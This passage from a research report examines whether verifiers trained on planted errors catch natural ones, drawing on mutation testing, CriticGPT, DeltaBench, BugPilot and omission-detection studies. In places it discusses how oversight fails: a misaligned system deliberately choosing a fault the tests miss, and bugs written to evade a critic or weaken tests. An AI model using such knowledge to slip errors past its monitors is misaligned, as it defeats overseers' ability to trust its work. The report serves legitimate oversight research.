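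Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that programmers had made in five open-source Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants of the corrected versions. For each fault, they compared a set of tests that missed it with the same set after a developer had added or strengthened one test to expose it. If the second set killed at least one mutant that the first did not, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants.

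By this measure, 262 of the faults (73%) were coupled. Some of that coupling arises only because the new test runs lines that no earlier test had run, which gives it a chance of killing any mutant on those lines. Of the new tests that ran new lines, 94% killed additional mutants. Of those that ran no new lines, 59% did, and they killed only two more mutants on average.

Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand. They judged that better versions of existing mutation rules could produce mutants coupled to 25 of them, and that new rules could do so for another seven. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63.

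| What was wrong | Faults | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 37 | Developers had to modify or rewrite it |
| Extra code | 7 | A special case that the program should not have had |
| A call to a similar but wrong method | 5 | Getting a percentage instead of a cumulative percentage |
| A safeguard missing in one place | 4 | Reading a value directly instead of through a method that first checks that it exists |
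| Numerical limits | 4 | Testing whether *u* × *v* is zero, when two tiny numbers can multiply to a result that the computer rounds to zero |
| Misuse of a library | 3 | Using a type of key that the library cannot compare reliably |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | The wrong code for an accented letter |

Faults with the algorithm are the largest group, at about a tenth of all 357 faults, and the closest to what this report calls a flawed design. Most of the 26 faults in the other groups look like local edits. The call to the wrong method, for example, differs from the right one by three letters. But a tool that follows fixed rules can't identify which methods are easy to confuse, and trying every possible swap would produce too many mutants to manage. A language model trained on a lot of code may well be able to identify them, and could plausibly plant many of these 26 faults. Wrong algorithms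 would then be the main gap.

The 73% figure probably also overstates the coupling effect. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept only faults that an automated test could trigger and that they could separate from unrelated changes. These requirements are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude any fault that a test can't reveal, and may exclude some of the faults that are spread across more of the code.

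### What a mutation score predicts

Even if most real faults are coupled to some mutant, a higher mutation score doesn't necessarily mean better detection of real faults. Just and colleagues found a correlation between the two, usually moderate or strong, and it persisted when they counted only mutants in code that both sets of tests had run. But they did not control for the number of tests. A larger set of tests will usually kill more mutants and expose more real faults, even if the two abilities are otherwise unrelated.

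In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with this in mind, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault they drew 10,000 random test sets of varying sizes, then 10,000 at each of several fixed sizes. When size varied, most correlations between mutation score and detection of the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they held size fixed, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

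They looked for the reason by comparing which tests each mutant and each real fault caused to fail. Half the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. Useful mutants therefore exist, but they have little effect on the score because the other 99% far outnumber them. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults*, a later study that used a different measure, found something similar. Of its 32,002 mutants, 9.92% were strongly coupled to one of 144 real faults, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

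Still, mutants are useful for improving tests. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of test sets with the highest mutation scores with random sets of the same size. Detection rates differed significantly for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the high-scoring sets were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. Researchers disagree about whether and how to control for size in such studies (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size*). The weak correlations therefore do not settle the question, but they are a good reason not to read a mutation score as an estimate of how many real faults the tests would catch.

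The same problem could easily affect comparisons between AI verifiers. A verifier that spends longer on each document, or flags more passages, will tend to find more planted errors and more natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found something like this in their critics, which caught more real bugs when they also reported more nonexistent ones. Researchers would need to compare verifiers at the same false-alarm rate and with the same computation before concluding that practice on planted errors improves a verifier's detection of natural errors.

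Unlike mutation tools, perturbers in AI games try to avoid detection, which makes them more like people who plant faults by hand. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, concluded that mutants resembled real faults but that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. This is thin evidence, because all their real faults came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. If the same is true of faults planted by language models, a verifier's score on subtle planted slips may underestimate how well it catches natural slips of the same sort.

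### Reading is not running

The main difficulty in applying this argument to oversight is that tests run the program. The test min(2, 1) catches a changed comparison, a changed return value and several combinations of the two, even if the person who wrote it thought of none of them. One test can catch both simple and complex faults because running the program combines the effects of every executed line into one output, which the tester compares with a known answer.

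A verifier that reads a report has no such output to inspect. To catch a tenfold dose, it compares a number with the trial's protocol. To catch forty missing patients, it counts the patients in the results, compares the total with the number enrolled, and checks whether the report accounts for the rest. Getting better at the first check won't necessarily make it better at the second, because the two errors need not appear in the same place in the text.

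The solver in SPC provides a kind of execution, but only for the validity check. The verifier receives only the text, so it has to predict the damage rather than observe it. Lean's type checker has the same role as the solver in the benchmark of wrong proofs by Ulusan and colleagues.

Some oversight can borrow more from software testing. If the agent's data cleaning and analysis exist as code, a reviewer could run them on invented patients for whom the drug has no effect. If the analysis keeps finding a benefit, something in it is biased, and the reviewer doesn't need to know which of the twenty cleaning choices is responsible. This would be a test in the mutation tester's sense, because the code is run and the correct answer is known. It would work only if the agent's choices were rules that could be rerun on new data, not case-by-case decisions made after looking at the results. It also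 wouldn't detect a misleading summary of correct numbers.

### When the work is not nearly correct

The competent programmer hypothesis is reasonable for much of what capable models produce. If an agent understands the task but makes a slip, a correct version of its work is only a few edits away, and small planted errors imitate such slips fairly well.

It fails when the agent has the wrong plan. In the drug trial, an agent that compares treated patients with people who declined to join has written a report that no small edit can fix. The elimination argument then rules out every nearby alternative, but the correct report is not among them. The 37 faulty algorithms show that even experienced human programmers, working on mature projects with thousands of tests, sometimes write a program that is some distance from a correct one.

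The argument is harder to apply to a system whose aim differs from its developer's. Such a system might deliberately write a program that is far from correct, which Budd and colleagues would call pathological and which their argument does not cover. It might also write a nearly perfect program with one harmful line. That program satisfies the competent programmer hypothesis, but the coupling effect, which is a claim about most faults, fails in that case. Tests that catch 99% of complex faults protect very well against a programmer who makes mistakes at random, but much less well against a system that can work out which faults the tests miss and choose one of them.

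## Whether skill at finding planted errors carries over to natural errors

Training a verifier on planted errors and testing it on both planted and natural ones is the most direct way to learn whether the skill transfers. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family of models, and a good part of the skill transferred. In December 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported a smaller experiment in which most of it did not.

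### CriticGPT: inserted bugs and detected bugs

The contractors who planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT could query an AI critic as they worked, and had to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers also updated the critic twice, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

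After planting a bug, the same contractor rated four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, and contained trivial or invented complaints, and how good it was overall compared with the others. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. For most results, they added a search that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by its reward model score plus a bonus for each passage it comments on.

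The critics were tested on two sets of faulty code. One set had bugs inserted by the same contractors who produced the training data. The other had bugs from answers that a rater in ChatGPT's ordinary training process had marked down for a clear fault. These detected bugs are natural errors, but a person had already noticed every one of them. They were less severe on average than the inserted bugs and easier for people to find.

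Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on detected bugs, which occurred naturally. The narrower margin does not prove that CriticGPT was worse at natural errors, because the human reviewers' job was also easier on those bugs.

Without the search, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic, but its critiques of the detected bugs could be less complete. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT's fewer, more accurate complaints and its smaller training budget. Compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar budget, CriticGPT was more complete and more accurate on detected bugs, so practice on inserted bugs did help with natural ones.

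McAleese and colleagues also report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. So the choice of planted errors affects which errors a verifier stops reporting, as well as which ones it learns to find. The search partly offset these omissions by making critiques longer, and it improved results on both sets.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people did the scoring. The suspected reason is that raters disagreed more when they had no description of a known bug, which made the reward model less reliable. If so, inserted bugs helped partly because they came with descriptions. Natural bugs with equally good descriptions might have worked as well or better, but the experiment did not test this.

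Two further tests used natural errors that nobody had pointed out beforehand, and they gave opposite results. In the first, people rechecked supposedly flawless ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, and confirmed serious problems in 24% of those that CriticGPT had flagged. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critiques may have persuaded some raters too easily, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

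The second test used hard competition problems. McAleese and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem with ChatGPT and paired one that passed the automated tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because finding the solutions took many attempts while the critic had only one. That imbalance could well arise in practice, since a system that makes many attempts and submits the most convincing one also selects for errors that are hard to see.

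McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs were "quite different" from natural errors and suggest training models to insert more realistic bugs. Their code samples were short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines, so the evidence that skill carries over is mostly about local errors.

### An experiment in which the skill did not carry over

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach language models to notice and fix their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. The idea came from self-driving cars, where developers can artificially shift a car's camera view off course during training and teach the model to steer back into its lane.

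Wu and colleagues trained small versions of Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each, on two tasks. One was multiplying four-digit numbers step by step. The other was 4 × 4 Sudoku, using puzzles that a player can solve by repeatedly filling a cell that has only one possible number. For each model and task, they trained one copy on correct solutions only and another on a mix in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors.

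One step in 1234 × 5678, for example, is 9872 + 86380 = 96252. A program changes the result to 106252, as if someone had carried a 1 by mistake. It then adds the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and repeats the correct step. The model learns to predict the admission and the correction but not the error, so it doesn't practise making mistakes.

Wu and colleagues based their planted errors on the mistakes of models trained only on correct solutions. For multiplication, they used six types of error, including carrying errors and changed digits. For Sudoku, half of the errors were invalid moves, and half were moves into a cell that still had more than one possible number.

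To test a model, Wu and colleagues cut off a solution just after its first error and had the model continue. Some of these errors were planted, and the others were natural errors made by the version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. They counted an error as recognised if the next line admitted the error, and as corrected if the line after that was right.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
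|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition dropped steeply in every case except Qwen2.5 on multiplication, and even there the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. Training on planted errors also improved the models' final answers only slightly. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly ten points for two models and not at all for gemma-3.

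### Why covering the right errors was not enough

Wu and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the planted errors did not match natural ones. They collected 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors and had the program generate 10,000 planted errors for each faulty step. Depending on the model, 95% to 99% of the natural errors exactly matched at least one planted error. The researchers did not run this check for Sudoku, so poorly chosen errors could still explain part of the fall from 94% to 8%.

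Requiring an error to appear at least once in 10,000 tries is a lenient standard, since an error that the program produces only once in 3,000 tries still has a 96% chance of passing. But rarity cannot fully explain why Qwen2.5 failed to correct most of its natural errors. For 70% of its natural errors, the program produced exactly the same error more than 15% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also considered whether checking a multiplication might be as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one. Recognition of natural errors collapsed in Sudoku too.

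They conclude that a model's natural errors depend on context in a way that planted errors do not reproduce. The program chose at random which steps to spoil. Qwen2.5, trained on correct solutions, got 92% of multiplication problems right. A problem takes about seven steps, so if the mistakes are spread evenly, the model gets about 99% of single steps right. Nearly all its practice was therefore on errors in steps it could already do. The natural errors in the test were all in steps that its twin had got wrong.

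This difference could matter a great deal. If a model can work out that 9872 + 86380 is 96252, a planted 106252 conflicts with its calculation, and it can learn to treat such conflicts as signs of error. When the model writes 106252 itself, its calculation probably gave that result, so there is no conflict. Consistent with this, when the models recognised an error but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the original wrong step.

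Still, this account is incomplete. Llama-3.2 got only 2% of the multiplication problems right, so many of its planted errors must have fallen on steps it could not do, yet it too did far worse on natural errors than on planted ones. Wu and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open.

### How both results can be right

The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | CriticGPT | Wu and colleagues |
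|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 family | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Task | Reviewing answers to real programming questions | Four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku |
| Who planted the errors | Contractors trying to get past a critic | A program choosing steps at random |
| Training | Reinforcement learning from ranked critiques | Imitation of a fixed admission and the correct step |
| Natural errors tested | ChatGPT's | Those of a twin model |
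| Skill before training | ChatGPT already caught many bugs | No sign of error correction |

The last row seems most important. ChatGPT could find many bugs without special training, so CriticGPT mainly had to learn to look harder and report what mattered. The small models had to learn error correction from planted errors alone, and the skill they learned was narrow. Planted errors may be much better at drawing out an ability a model already has than at creating a new one.

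The difference in training methods supports the same conclusion. A contractor ranking critiques could reward one that found a natural bug as well as the planted one, because the ratings also covered other serious problems. In the multiplication data, every admission followed an error that the program had planted.

Model size probably matters, but it does not explain the results alone, since SPC's 7-billion-parameter verifier also improved modestly on human-labelled natural errors. Whether the verifier checks another model or itself may matter more. A model correcting itself has all of its own blind spots, which a separate critic need not share. CriticGPT was only partly separate, because it came from the same family of models as ChatGPT. A copy of the overseen system is therefore a risky choice of verifier, however well it finds planted errors.

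Wu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about large verifiers, because it did not count false alarms and its tasks gave no opportunity to use the background knowledge that a large verifier can use. But it refutes the assumption that a verifier will handle natural errors well as long as the planted errors look like them.

### Test sets of errors that nobody planted

DeltaBench, the collection of long solutions on which SPC's detection rate fell, can test whether a verifier trained on planted errors also finds natural ones. He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* They collected 1,236 solutions by three reasoning models to problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions average about 4,400 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Annotators with master's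 degrees or doctorates divided the work by subject and labelled the errors section by section. All the errors are natural, though automated checks first selected solutions that were likely to contain some.

The verifier has to name every faulty section, not just the first. The best model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures for each solution and is then averaged across solutions, was 40.8%. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current verifiers.

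The pattern across error types may last longer. He and colleagues compared four verifiers on the five most common types. All four did best on calculation errors and worst on strategy errors, where the solution takes the wrong approach, though one verifier scored equally low on another type. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 score of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Calculation errors are also the easiest type to plant in one step, so a test built from them would probably make these verifiers look better than they are. In the mathematics solutions, calculation errors made up only 15% of all errors, fewer than reasoning errors.

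DeltaBench also has some evidence on self-correction in larger models. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 33% at finding errors in other models' solutions and 21% in its own, and the other two reasoning models showed smaller drops. Shared blind spots would produce such drops. But DeepSeek-R1's errors might be harder for any verifier to find, and He and colleagues do not report how other models did on the same solutions.

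*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, contains both natural and planted errors across five data sets, and the source of the errors varies by data set. The last column below gives the share of flawed items for which the best model identified the same flaw as the experts.

| Data set | Where the flaws come from | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural: GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions | 80% |
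| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | Mostly natural: models argue for an answer they were given, which is wrong half the time | 82–87% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Planted: GPT-4 spoils a correct solution and the researchers check it | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Planted: GPT-4 drafts a deceptive solution, which experts usually revise | 69% |
| Python650 | Planted: GPT-4 adds a bug to a working program and tests confirm it | Not measured |

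CELS is a borderline case between planted and natural errors. Nobody told the models which errors to make, but a model that has to defend a wrong answer must make an error somewhere in its argument.

The scores show no clear gap between planted and natural flaws, but the subjects also differ, so this isn't evidence that the two are equally hard. A medical answer with a natural error isn't comparable to a physics solution with a planted one. A fair comparison would need natural and planted errors in answers to the same questions, matched for difficulty, and none of the five data sets has them. Recchia and colleagues warn that introducing flaws is partly artificial and that the results may not resemble the errors of a deceptive model.

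Python650 includes arguments about whether each program works. When models had to explain what was wrong with a flawed argument, the best one succeeded 77% of the time. For arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, it succeeded only 40% of the time. Experts also disagreed more about these arguments, so part of the difference may come from uncertain labels. Even so, a validity check like SPC's, which keeps an error only if it makes the final answer wrong, discards this harder kind.

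The data sets also show that natural errors can be slow to check and hard to label with certainty. Clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question in Adversarial MedQA. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside as unreliable. In the surgery part of CELS, both reviewers found fault with 598 sentences, and only one reviewer found fault with another 479. A perturber's answer key is unambiguous by comparison, at least for the errors the perturber planted.

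A study's design can prevent it from using existing collections of natural errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) examines verifiers that review an AI agent's steps before the agent carries them out. Most of its evidence comes from injected errors, and its check on natural errors had only 31 pairs. In that check, reviewing three steps at once raised detection by 9.7 percentage points over reviewing one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.2 to 25.8, so there may be no effect. An existing collection of labelled agent errors could not supply more natural cases. Its agents had used the result of each step to choose the next, and a verifier cannot judge those later steps if it has to treat the earlier ones as not yet done.

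### Errors from honest attempts

A perturber can try to solve a difficult task instead of editing correct work, and researchers can keep the attempts that fail. Wu and colleagues considered training on a model's own errors but saw that this would require an efficient and accurate way to identify them. For software, existing tests often provide one.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used those tests to compare bugs from honest attempts with deliberate ones. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 access to 128 Python projects. In one condition the agent had to introduce a subtle bug, and in the other it had to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug, and a language model wrote a bug report from the test's output.

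They compared both with two existing collections. R2E-Gym recreates bugs by undoing changes that human programmers made, and SWE-Smith has programs and language models rewrite existing code until tests fail. The last row of the table shows the share of problems a 32-billion-parameter model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, after extra training on each source. Without the extra training, it solved 49.9%.

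| | R2E-Gym | SWE-Smith | Deliberate bugs | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Bugs fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Bugs fixed by GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Bugs fixed by GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified after extra training | 50.7% | 50.5% | 49.9% | 51.9% |

Bugs from honest attempts were the hardest for the two stronger models, though GPT-4o had more trouble with the deliberate ones. The bugs from honest attempts were also more varied. Most of the deliberate bugs were either faulty record-keeping between calls or unintended changes to shared data, both of which the agent's instructions had suggested.

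*BugPilot*'s instructions also allowed bugs that span several files, but the agent usually changed only one. The wording of the task influences the size of a planted bug. *WitnessGym* (2026) tells its bug-planting agent to keep the edit "localized, realistic", while the prompt in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) requires the agent to remove code from a minimum number of files and weaken the tests that would catch the damage. Deliberate bugs can therefore be large, but *BugPilot*'s results suggest that a perturber must be required, not just allowed, to plant large ones.

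The honest attempts had a requirement too, since the feature had to involve related changes in at least two files. Their size is misleading because it measures the whole feature, and the fault may be a single line in two hundred. More than half of the files were new, and about half of the added lines were documentation. Real bugs can also be small. Those in SWE-bench Verified involve 1.2 files on average, which is closer to the deliberate bugs than to the honest attempts.

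The gains from training were small. The two-point improvement from honest attempts is about ten problems out of 500. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the same supervised training lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on these bugs raised it to 42.2%. Training on bugs from multi-file features gave no clear advantage on the benchmark's 40 multi-file problems, where every version solved less than 3%.

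A failing test is also an imperfect validity check, because it shows that a program's behaviour changed but not necessarily that it got worse. In two published examples, tests failed after changes that were not obviously errors. In one, the agent had apparently added a module to Faker, a library that generates made-up names and addresses, and the test failed because its list of expected modules did not include the new one. In the other, the test failed because the agent had improved the contrast of a colour scheme.

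*BugPilot* trains models to fix bugs. The model receives a bug report, so it already knows that something is wrong, whereas a verifier has to decide whether anything is. Sonwane and colleagues' results make honest attempts a promising source of errors for training a verifier, but the paper does not show that such errors improve one.

The method also depends on having tests. If researchers asked an agent to write the drug-trial report a hundred times, some of the reports would probably contain natural omissions and biased cleaning choices, but no program would pick those reports out. Experts would have to read them, which would take time comparable to the clinicians' half-hours. Sonwane and colleagues also note that as agents improve, they will break fewer tests and so produce fewer bugs to collect. They suggest collecting errors from the weaker model in training instead. That would maintain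 the supply, but a verifier meant to oversee the stronger agent would then be trained on a weaker one's mistakes.

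## Planting omissions

The perturber can try to plant an error simply by deleting a sentence from sound work, keeping it as the answer key, and asking the verifier what is missing. Many deletions don't create an error, because a good document tends to repeat what matters.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, ran into this when they built a benchmark of clinical notes. AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three earlier audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The usual automatic check is a second language model, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such a judge can detect a missing fact. They work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend, but they have released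 the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all of the judges' verdicts.

### Making a fact disappear

A perturber needs a complete note to start from. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but these notes are often incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and over half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. An answer key that listed only a newly deleted fact would leave out the facts that were already missing.

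They therefore built the answer key from the transcript:

1. A model that sees only the transcript writes a fact sheet, which lists what a complete note has to include. Each item is a single fact with a short supporting quotation.
2. Three further model calls check that the transcript supports each fact, that the facts matter clinically, and that nothing on the sheet came from anywhere else. If a sheet still has a serious problem after one revision, Fox and colleagues discard it.
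3. They use the sheet to repair the clinician's note, which gives them a clean version.
4. They remove one fact from the clean note. A panel of models from different families then checks that the fact has gone and that the note still reads naturally.

They tested the first two steps on consultations that people had written along with lists of facts. On the 27 sheets that passed the checks, the procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. It is less certain that the clean notes are complete, since 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest completeness check.

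A missing allergy matters more than a missing remark about the weather, so the benchmark grades each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two frontier models using their own judgement hardly agreed on these grades, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66, though they were a different pair grading different facts. Where they disagreed, the benchmark uses the lower grade.

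Deletion turned out to be hard at the last step. Of 1,791 facts in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place, as did 52% of the critical facts that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. Fox and colleagues tried to remove 126 facts completely, and the panel accepted only 71 of the results. The other 55 (44%) failed mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. When they deliberately left a trace of the fact, the panel accepted 114 of 151.

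Suppose a patient has a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain when pressed below the right ribs and suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The doctor's note might record the sign under "Examination" and again under "Assessment", as the reason for the diagnosis. The benchmark distinguishes three results of trying to delete the sign from the note.

| What survives | In this example | Pairs in the benchmark |
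|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neither section mentions the sign | 150 |
| A fragment | "Examination" mentions that the doctor tested for the sign, but not the result | 86 |
| A restatement | "Examination" omits the sign, but "Assessment" still cites it | 57 |

Each pair contains a clean note and the same note with one fact removed. For comparison, another 202 pairs have a commission error instead of an omission.

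The failed removals bias any game built this way. A fact is easy to delete if the note mentions it once, but usually survives if it runs through the whole note, so the planted omissions tend to be facts that were minor in the note. Natural omissions need not have this bias, because a scribe that misses the Murphy's sign while listening never writes it down, and so leaves no second mention to remove.

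### What the judges missed

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all built on the same GPT-family model. The designs differed in whether they checked only that the transcript supported the note or also checked that the note was complete, whether they gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and whether they ran once or eight times.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean version, counting ties as half. The judge scores the two notes separately, and a judge that guesses gets 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

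Four of the designs were not told to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The four that were told to check completeness still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

Outside a benchmark, a judge sees a single note, with no paired version to compare it with. The design that did best at paired discrimination flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones, which is no better than noise. The two yes-or-no designs that checked completeness flagged about 42% and 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

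Rewording the judge's prompt made little difference. The prompt for the company's production judge said that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26% without more false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12% of clean notes. An automatic prompt optimiser produced no improvement that carried over to new notes. A judge from the Gemini family had the same weakness in paired comparisons, though one design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%.

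The judges built on the GPT-family model had to answer briefly, without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between those errors and omissions did not close.

### Nothing to attend to

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness on a simpler task. In *AbsenceBench*, they gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

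Fu and colleagues then inserted lines from a Harry Potter data set into poems and code instead of deleting lines. Three models tested both ways found nearly all the insertions in poems and scored at least 86% on code. Fu and colleagues report that the models' scores on deletions were lower by an average of 56.9%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text as it processes each new word. Every earlier word supplies a "key", and the model weights the words by how well their keys match the current word's "query". A deleted line has no key to match. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

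That result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker would help any reader who did not know where to look. The insertions were also easier to spot than a plausible false statement would be, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem. Fox and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect. The models in *AbsenceBench* date from early 2025 or before, and an agent that can run an ordinary file-comparison program could now do the task almost perfectly. A clinical note can't be checked this way, because there is no complete original to compare it with.

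*AbsenceBench* also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This matters for an error-injection game because a perturber normally plants just one omission.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Joshua Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted factual errors, and about the same share of the omissions. Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative, because the task and texts were different and they did not test physicians on the notes from their own study.

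### Why a reviewer cannot certify completeness

The explanation based on attention applies to only one kind of machine, but part of the difficulty would remain for any reviewer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the researchers who built SPC, argue this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They study answer keys, which are supposed to list every acceptable answer to a question.

Let *S* be the set of acceptable answers and *L* the list in the key. Suppose the reviewer can ask a perfect judge whether a given candidate belongs to *S*. The reviewer has to name the candidate in each question, can ask fewer questions than there are candidates outside *L*, and has no information about how many answers *S* contains.

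If *L* includes a wrong answer, the reviewer can see it and expose it with one question. A missing answer is harder to detect. Suppose two possible versions of *S* agree about everything in *L*, but *L* is complete for one and lacks one answer from the other. Unless the reviewer happens to name that answer, the judge's replies will be identical for both versions, so the reviewer cannot know which is real.

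A quiz asks for a country whose English name ends in "-stan", and its answer key lists Afghanistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and, by mistake, Iran. A reviewer reading the key can strike out Iran at once, but will notice that Tajikistan is missing only if they think of it themselves.

A reviewer who knows that there are seven such countries can count six correct answers and conclude that one is missing, without knowing which. A reader of the drug-trial report could also discover by counting that forty patients are missing. Alternatively, a reviewer with a list of all the world's countries can go through it and check whether each one belongs in the answer.

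Chen and colleagues conclude only that "omission cannot be certified absent". Without a count or a full list of candidates, finding nothing missing does not prove that nothing is missing. Their argument does not rule out noticing an omission, and a good reviewer often thinks of the missing item.

If each round of review only strikes out wrong entries, the key becomes more accurate but stays just as incomplete. A report that has passed several rounds of fact-checking may therefore contain few false statements but still have every omission it started with.

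Chen and colleagues took answer keys, added two wrong entries or removed two right ones, and asked a model to repair the result. On lists of synonyms, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model caught 86% of the planted additions and 15% of the planted omissions. A 72-billion-parameter version caught 38% of the omissions, but it proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that was already complete.

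A second test used a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.1, and a simpler task. The reviewer saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", so it could check every candidate. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the correct keys and additions for 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues found an advantage of 30 percentage points on wrong entries and 9 points on missing ones. The 95% interval for missing entries runs from −1 to 20, so the reviewer may not have detected omissions at all.

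The formal argument cannot explain this failure, because all the candidates were on the page. The model apparently did not check them one by one. It probably would have done better if it had been allowed to reason. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list the valid words itself, its F1 score was 67% without reasoning and 98% with it. They did not test reviewers that had a checklist, the correct count, or help from other models.

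### Listing the facts before checking

If a verifier has to name possible omissions, it can list them before it reads the work. Fox and colleagues recommend this fix. The verifier checks whether a note contains each fact established in the consultation, instead of checking whether anything is missing.

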